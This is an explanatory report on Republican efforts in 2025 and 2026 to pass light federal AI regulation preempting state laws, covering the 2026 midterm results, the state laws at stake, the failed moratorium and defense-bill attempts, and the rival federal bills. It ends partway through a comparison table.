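# The Republican effort to secure light federal AI regulation before the Democratic Congress of January 2027

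## How was AI regulated in the United States, and what did the 2026 election change?

At the end of 2026 the United States had no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Several states had passed their own, and since 2025 Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration had tried to limit what those state laws could do. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress and were due to take control in January 2027. Republicans tried to use the remaining weeks to pass a federal law that would place few binding duties on AI companies and leave states little room to add more, an approach that supporters call "light-touch" and critics call weak.

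### Federal policy without a federal statute

Federal rules against fraud and discrimination applied to businesses that used AI as they did to any other, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could enforce some of them. Congress had also passed narrow measures such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But no federal statute required the developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents.

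The Trump administration preferred to promote the AI industry and rely on its promises. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) traces this policy from the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The plan called for faster infrastructure permits, fewer regulatory obstacles and more exports of American AI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI; an order issued the same day as the accord directed agencies to adopt it.) Technology executives who signed the accord committed their companies to company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. The accord created no regulator but left open the possibility of later legislation.

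Congress had discussed regulating AI and then moved on. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, recalled that serious interest had lasted about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Weissman wants stricter rules, so his impatience is unsurprising, but Congress's legislative record supports his basic point.

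### The state laws at stake

In 2025 lawmakers in all fifty states introduced bills on AI. Three state laws matter most to the dispute in Washington. California and New York each have one on the dangers of very capable models, and Colorado has one on automated decisions about people.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on the few companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes materially to a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also publish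 a report on each new model it releases, but it does not need the state's permission to release one. After a critical safety incident, a company has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

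Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 brought its text close to that of California's law. It differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident and in setting up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

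Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. The act, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care and similar matters. It required both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required the businesses to assess the systems' effects. The legislature first postponed the start from February to June 2026. Then, in May 2026, it replaced the act with a narrower law that drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, keeps the duties to tell people when such a system is in use, explain decisions that go against them and offer a review by a human.

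A federal statute might also displace other state laws, not all of them passed by Democrats. Since January 2026, Texas, which has a Republican legislature and governor, has prohibited AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Illinois has rules on discrimination by employers who use AI in hiring.

### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute which ones may no longer apply. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for the states. An executive order, such as the one President Trump issued against state AI laws in December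 2025, cannot by itself preempt state law.

How much a preemptive law changes depends on whether it sets a floor, which state rules may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 30 days. Under a floor, a company would still have to report to California within 15 days and, from January, to New York within 72 hours. Under a ceiling, neither state could require the report before day 30. The company's federal duty is the same in both cases. Only the clause about the states differs, which is why so much of the argument over AI bills concerns that clause.

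A moratorium forbids states to pass or enforce AI laws for a set number of years, and it need not replace those laws with a federal rule. In the example, California and New York could not enforce their deadlines, so the company would have no deadline unless Congress had set one.

### The calendar

American elections take place in early November, but the old Congress stays in office until noon on 3 January. Its meetings between the election and that date are called the lame-duck session. Members who have lost their seats or are retiring can still vote, and the outgoing majority still chairs the committees and decides which bills reach the floor. In 2026, Republicans held the majority in both chambers. Some 60 representatives had chosen not to run for the House again.

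A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers when a Congress ends, and its sponsors have to start again in the next one. With so few working days left, a contested bill has little chance of passing on its own. Its backers therefore try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as a government funding bill or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. If leaders attach an AI provision to the NDAA, a member who dislikes the provision must either accept it or vote against the whole defense bill. But the bill's managers want it to pass and may drop any provision that endangers it.

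New York's and Colorado's AI laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Two days later, the new members' terms begin and Democrats gain control of Congress's schedule. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto the bills they pass.

### The election result

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 1 December the Democrats led by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. By 5 December the House count had reached 260 to 173, with two Louisiana seats going to a runoff. The Senate figure includes two independents who sit with the Democrats.

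| Chamber | Before the election | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House | 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats | at least 260 Democrats, at least 173 Republicans |
| Senate | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats and allies | 56 Democrats and allies, 44 Republicans |

Democrats won the largest House majority of any party since the 1990 election. They led the national House vote by more than 14 points, the widest margin for either party since 1974. Their Senate gains included seats in Iowa, South Carolina, Texas and Kansas. Franzen notes that the party had last won a Senate race in Kansas in 1932. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become speaker of the House. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, also of New York, as their leader on 1 December.

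Democrats also gained power in the states, whose AI laws are the subject of the dispute. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, which gives them 30, their first majority since 2011. The party also gained full control of government in six more states and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Governors sign AI laws and attorneys general often enforce them. Republicans who want to limit state regulation therefore face more states that are likely to regulate AI and a Congress that is less likely to stop them.

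### What voters said about AI and data centers

AI was a bigger issue in the 2026 campaign than in any earlier one. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the higher electricity bills that many people blame on data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI. It is less clear whether these issues decided votes, and the answer depends on how the question is worded.

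The most widely circulated figure comes from the NBC News exit poll, which asked voters how much of a factor "AI and data centers" had been in their vote for Congress. The pollster Lundry (2026) reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that 23% called them a crucial factor and 33% a major one, for a total of 56%. The AP Voter Poll asked about "AI data centers" and found a similar share, about one voter in four, answering "crucial", so NBC's figure is a majority only when "major" answers are included. Far more voters in the NBC poll called other issues crucial or major factors, including government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%) and the war in Iran (74%).

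Very few voters named data centers as their top issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a pre-election NBC poll in which 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot, 3% also said data centers mattered most to their vote, ranking the issue 14th of 15.

An experiment by TrueDot helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but its money cannot easily explain a 24-point difference between random halves of the same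 survey. If NBC's question worked like TrueDot's direct version, as it seems to have, then 56% probably overstates how many votes the issue moved.

Opinion on data centers themselves is much clearer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities in the network's exit polls opposed having one built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Lundry puts national opposition at 76%, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed. NBC also found 76%, but this may not be independent confirmation, since the two networks have shared a single exit poll in past elections. Lundry also tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46.

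But opposing a data center is different from having a view on who should regulate AI models. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. The exit-poll question combined "AI" and "data centers", so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of the issues SB 53 covers. It also didn't ask whether Congress should override the states. A separate CBS News (2026) report on the exit polls attributes the Democratic victory largely to discontent with the economy, noting that voters who said the economy was bad, or that their own finances had worsened, backed Democrats for the House.

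It is also unclear whether attacking data centers won seats. Lundry points to Democrats who did so and won, among them Sherrod Brown, who took an Ohio Senate seat by about five points after advertisements that called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so these wins are weak evidence for the effect of any one message. Reason argues that the issue did hurt Republicans, but it also mentions an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its explanation, which could be right, is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats little to set themselves apart.

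Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI policy, and the evidence fits that reading better than Lau and colleagues' claim that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate." Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix he thought public hostility to AI and data centers was clear, but he expected progressives, centrists and conservatives to propose quite different policies in response.

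## What did Republicans try to do between the election and January?

It is hard to tell how much Republicans pushed for a federal AI law after the election. Earlier in 2026, the White House had sought preemption, and the speaker of the House had asked AI companies to regulate themselves. Members still had a defense bill to finish when they returned in November, but it is unclear whether any Republican offered preemption text for that bill or any other. So far, claims of a concerted lame-duck push are mostly inferred from party leaders' earlier goals and the approaching deadline. Year-end bills are often negotiated in private, so Republicans may have tried even though no text is known.

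### Positions before the election

In June the White House offered to back three online safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free speech groups objected.

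Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana said on 15 September that the leading AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He also ruled out a "moratorium", by which he meant a pause in AI development rather than a moratorium on state AI laws. He thought a pause would make the United States lose its lead over China.

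Senators of both parties had been discussing a bill on AI safety, but the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Most members of Congress left Washington that week until after the election.

### The first weeks after the vote

In his first reported comment on the states after the election, on 6 November, Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports the remark and notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. The story describes the Democrats' plans for January at some length but mentions no Republican plan to pass a law first.

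At least one outside supporter of light regulation was looking past the lame-duck session. On 13 November, Londono argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the next Congress could pass a good light-touch law. Democrats would need Trump's signature, so they would have a reason to accept milder rules than they wanted. On this view, the veto gives Republicans bargaining power until January 2029, so they have less need to hurry. But a veto can't stop the state laws that take effect on 1 January, so anyone whose main aim is preemption still needs Congress to act.

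Democrats, meanwhile, were preparing for their majority. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned one bill to require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and another to clarify that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Schumer named consumers' energy costs as a priority. By 20 November Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the new Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

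Democrats had not agreed on who should write those rules. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who lost the leadership contest to Schumer, had backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer had not taken a position, and some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel because it would take work away from their own.

### The defense bill

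The NDAA was the obvious vehicle for a late AI provision. Each chamber passes its own version of the bill, and negotiators then write a single text that both must approve. They can add provisions that neither version contained, so preemption could enter the bill even if neither chamber had voted on it. Republican leaders had considered this route a year earlier, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on it in December 2025, saying the NDAA wasn't the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. As of 6 December 2026, it was unclear whether anyone had proposed it again for that year's bill.

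The defense bill did attract other AI proposals. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators wanted to relax antitrust law for AI. Antitrust law limits agreements between rival companies, so an exemption could make it easier for developers to coordinate, for example on safety. It would not by itself override a state law such as SB 53.

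Chip exports drew more attention in November. The Senate's version of the NDAA proposed export controls on AI chips, but the version the House passed did not. Pressure for stricter controls grew after The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China.

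The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced chips on 16 November. Three days later Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. They showed that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip the administration had agreed to let it sell there.

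Lau and colleagues describe the push for tighter export controls as bipartisan. Republicans who joined it wanted a stricter rule for one part of the AI industry, so it is misleading to treat the whole party as opposed to AI regulation. But export controls govern the sale of hardware abroad. Congress could tighten them without changing any state AI law or creating a federal duty for AI developers to publish safety plans.

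### Objectors and lobbyists

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, which is an objection to executive action, not to a statute passed by Congress.

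Some Republicans also want their states to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator and is about to join that chamber.

AI companies had plenty of reason to lobby in these weeks. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. This does not show what the companies asked for, and lobbyists do not have to file their reports for October to December until 20 January 2027. Those reports will list the bills and issues that each client paid them to work on, but will not separate the weeks before the election from the weeks after it. Lobbyists also do not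 have to disclose which side of an issue a client was on.

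## Why had Congress passed no such law before the election?

Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency from January 2025, but they passed no law limiting state AI regulation before the 2026 election. Their leaders tried twice in 2025 to pass one as part of a larger bill. In 2026 some Republicans worked with Democrats on bills that would also put duties on AI developers, but Congress passed none of them.

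### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House approved it on 22 May 2025 as section 43201 of Trump's tax and spending bill, according to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. PolitiFact noted that it exempted state laws that make AI systems easier to buy, deploy and operate. The moratorium put no new duties on AI developers to replace the rules it blocked.

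Republicans used a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans had 53. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their main purpose, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group. A plain ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money, so the House version was unlikely to survive.

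On 5 June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, therefore proposed to make the moratorium a condition of grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which had about $42 billion to help states extend internet access. A state could keep regulating AI if it gave up the grants. Reason (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules, found on 21 June that this version complied with the Byrd Rule. According to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), it complied because parts of the section now had an official cost estimate showing a small effect on the budget.

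This solved the procedural problem but gave senators a new reason to object. On 25 June the committee added $500 million in new grants, and Cruz maintained that the AI condition applied only to that money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that the text let the Commerce Department take back grants it had already promised and attach the condition when it promised them again. The new money was only 1.2% of the $42.45 billion she thought was at risk. Cantwell wanted to defeat the moratorium, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, also saw a problem with existing grants. They wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the text needed fixing on this point and that the parliamentarian had not yet ruled on it.

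Some Republican senators objected to the threat to popular internet grants, and some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Markup adds that dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Outside the Senate, the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the moratorium. Most Republican governors also opposed it in a letter to Congress led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, according to WPLN.

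Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican opponent. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a milder version, which would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. But critics pointed out that a state still could not enforce an exempted law if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that advocacy groups had warned Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists.

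Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. In a speech that Andrews quotes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she listed measures on online privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass, and added, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

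That count overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, so not every senator who voted for it opposed preemption. The real margin was probably very thin. Andrews counts four Republicans who had vocally opposed the provision from the start. Together with the 47 Democrats and their allies, they had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. If only three had opposed it and every other Republican had stood by Cruz, the vote would have been tied 50 to 50 and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill.

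Even then, the AI provision would have had to pass the House again, where the Republican majority was also small. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members who said they would not support the final bill if it included the provision.

### The 2025 defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, the NDAA. In November, Trump called for one federal standard in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes". White House AI chief David Sacks and a coalition of technology companies backed the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

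Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA did not have to satisfy the Byrd Rule, so negotiators could have combined preemption with federal duties for AI companies. But ending debate in the Senate required 60 votes, so the backers needed at least seven Democrats even if every Republican voted with them. Their best hope was that Congress treated the NDAA as a bill it had to pass.

The idea never came to a vote. Scalise gave up on it on 2 December, though he told reporters that leaders were "still looking at other places". Earlier that week, Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota had called it "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". Fox News reported that Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, three Republicans who had fought the summer's moratorium, welcomed Scalise's decision.

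The three disagreed about what Congress should do instead. Hawley agreed that it should set one national standard, and suggested it begin by banning chatbots for minors. Blackburn wanted federal rules to protect "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good AI law and thought the country would be better off if it passed "a lot fewer laws". They could agree to stop a preemption bill, but a bill that won Hawley's support might well have lost Johnson's.

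Democrats and outside groups also opposed the measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with getting it removed, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. ARI has an interest in describing its side as broad and powerful, but its list resembles the list of opponents from the summer.

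Transformer blamed the failure on Scalise and Cruz's two attempts at preemption "without a meaningful federal standard", which it said had united child-safety groups, supporters of Steve Bannon on the right and supporters of Bernie Sanders on the left in opposition. It predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in a third attempt, and noted that a shift had already begun. Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had endorsed a framework that Transformer thought the industry would have found too expansive six months earlier.

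### From a moratorium to a framework

Republicans changed what they proposed in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte of California said the moratorium had never been a "long-term solution", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He wanted a national framework that would work alongside state law, and had already announced a bill, the Great American AI Act, at a January hearing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave few details at that hearing of what the White House wanted. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) describes members of both parties questioning Kratsios about the government's AI standards center.

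The White House published its own framework on 20 March. That day, in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Scalise, Speaker Johnson and three committee chairs promised to act on it. The framework concentrated on children, creators, censorship and communities' say over data centers, and would have overruled most state AI regulation. Democrats objected that it left out workers, privacy, transparency and remedies for consumers, among other things, according to *Tech bull and bear cases AI framework*.

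Still, some senior Democrats left room for a deal. Cantwell told Politico in late March that her talks with the White House were "at that conceptual level", according to *Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026). Tony Samp, a lobbyist quoted in the article, pointed out that neither she nor Schumer had publicly denounced the framework. He thought they might be waiting to see legislative text.

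On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, and required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. The sponsors called it a discussion draft and asked for comments.

Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports objections from both AI safety groups and the technology industry. ARI, a safety group, had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the draft was out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's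 attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection in return for what it took from the states. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the effort in general but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". Stronger audits might have reassured some safety groups, but they would have given companies less reason to want the bill.

Trahan said on 9 June that she was open to changes and hoped for action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill on advanced models, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one of the Democrats, Scott Peters of California, credited researchers and civil society groups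 with improving the draft. Another, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass.

### The dispute over children's safety

A separate package was moving through the Senate. Blackburn, who had done the most to defeat the moratorium, now proposed to preempt state AI laws. In exchange, she wanted the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, two of the measures the White House had offered to support in June.

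The difficulty was with the House, where Republicans had advanced their own version of the children's bill in June. It left out the Senate version's "duty of care", a legal obligation for online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. In 2024 the Senate had passed a bill containing the Senate version by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House. Blackburn and Cruz met Trump on 20 July 2026 but left without his final endorsement, and news reports differed on how far Cruz supported the package. According to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), the two chambers then had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

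Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee and would not return to the Senate, so her influence there had an end date.

### What the House did not vote on

By mid-September the House had produced many AI bills but no major AI law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor. Republican leaders, who controlled the schedule, did give floor time on 16 September to a bill about who pays for the power that data centers use.

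The FRONTIER Act was stuck at an earlier stage, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said on 1 July that people should not "count out" an AI framework in 2026, according to Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*. By 16 September he would not commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not happen until 2027. "I think a bill of that magnitude needs work," he told Politico, whose report Mark (2026) reposted in *No AI regulation until next year*. Guthrie still called the bill a starting point, and OpenAI supported key parts of it.

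Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to postpone the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House left anyway.

### The Senate talks and Cruz's objection

The Senate seemed more promising for a few weeks. Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. According to people familiar with the talks, a main reason for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements at the same time. At least one leading company therefore wanted stricter regulation than Speaker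 Johnson did.

But the negotiators did not have enough support. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported Cantwell's public concerns about how far the bill would go. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Thune, who controlled the floor as majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, and that Trump was dismissing the alarm about AI as a "hoax".

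In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) report that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a narrower bill of his own, said a broader one would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session. Cruz said he was frustrated, but he was less pessimistic than Kennedy. When the talks stalled on 29 September, he told Everett and Gold that the committee would have to take up any bill in the lame-duck session because he and Klobuchar had no bipartisan agreement yet.

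The last obstacle is unclear. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* summarizes a Punchbowl News report that blamed disagreements with Anthropic, but the summary is one line long and relies on unnamed sources.

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a Democratic bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards for developers. Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that a federal law deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs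 feted at White House* (2026).

Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number, but his complaint about the states mattered more to the larger dispute. Warner proposed federal duties without the preemption Republicans wanted, while the White House was celebrating a voluntary accord with the same companies.

Hawley had opposed federal preemption in 2025, but he supported federal regulation. That day, unlike most of his party, he argued in The Washington Post that developers should have to submit models for testing before release, for national security reasons. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill to set up a federal testing program. Earlier that month, Hawley had demanded answers from OpenAI about a cyberattack that grew out of one of its tests.

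### Republican divisions or weak federal duties?

One explanation for these failures is that Republicans were divided over states' rights and child safety. This accounts well for the defeat of the moratorium, because the budget bill needed no Democratic votes and so a handful of Republican defections decided the outcome. Republicans also disagreed within states. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida backed limits on AI in early 2026, while the Republican speaker of the state's House preferred to leave the subject to federal regulators, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

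The other explanation is that Republicans offered preemption without federal duties strong enough to win Democrats. They did not need Democratic votes in the budget fight, but stronger duties might have kept Blackburn's support. She objected less to preemption itself than to getting too little for it. In 2025 she complained that the states had passed AI laws while Congress had not, and by July 2026 she was ready to accept preemption in return for federal protections. The Byrd Rule made it very hard for Republicans to offer their dissenters such protections in a budget bill, because a duty for an online platform to protect children has little to do with the budget.

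Leaders withdrew the defense bill proposal before either chamber voted on it, so it is unclear whether opposition from Republican senators or from the Democrats whose votes they needed was decisive. Thune's talk of states' rights suggests that he was worried about his own members, but even a united Republican party would have been seven votes short.

Weak duties do less to explain why no law passed in 2026. The June draft included audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, and safety groups still opposed it. Democrats did not reject it as a bloc. Three sponsored it, and Jeffries, then the House minority leader, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI. The draft might have won enough Democratic votes to pass the House, but Republican leaders never brought it to a vote.

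By September 2026 the most important division among Republicans had shifted from which level of government should regulate AI to whether the largest developers should have binding duties. Obernolte, Hawley and, within limits, Cruz were willing to impose them. Trump and Speaker Johnson, who had more control over what could become law, preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. A bill without binding duties was unlikely to get 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill with them had no clear way to pass the House or get Trump's signature.

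Some Democrats were asking in the spring whether to wait for a deal until they had won at least the House and could demand better terms. But there is little evidence that waiting prevented a deal. Trahan kept negotiating all summer, and House Democrats and Warner both pushed for action in September. In the Senate, Cantwell had publicly and consistently insisted on a stronger standard, so her resistance to the Klobuchar bill can be explained without the election.

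## What would the rival bills do to state laws and to AI companies?

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would impose safety duties on the largest AI developers, and several of those duties resemble those in California's SB 53. Only the White House framework is clearly "light-touch". The proposals differ more sharply over state laws. Four proposals from March to September would block at least some state AI laws, while two from 19 November would let states keep stricter laws.

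Four earlier texts are the best guide to what a lame-duck law might have contained, since it is unclear whether any Republican put forward a new one in November. They are the White House's recommendations to Congress of 20 March, the draft Great American AI Act of 4 June, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, and the Senate bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The FRONTIER Act is a formal bill, H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the House science committee as a second committee that may review it. The terms of the Senate bill are known only from people close to the talks.

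The November plans are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act.

| Text | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | State laws blocked | State laws spared | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | No special class of developer | Child-safety measures; no safety plans or incident reports for frontier developers | Existing regulators | Rules on AI development; undue burdens on lawful use; penalties on developers for misuse by others | General child, consumer and fraud laws; zoning; a state's own use of AI | No end date proposed in the governors' summary |
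| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Public safety frameworks; audits twice a year | Up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general keep a role | Laws specifically on model development | Laws on use or deployment; general laws | Three years |
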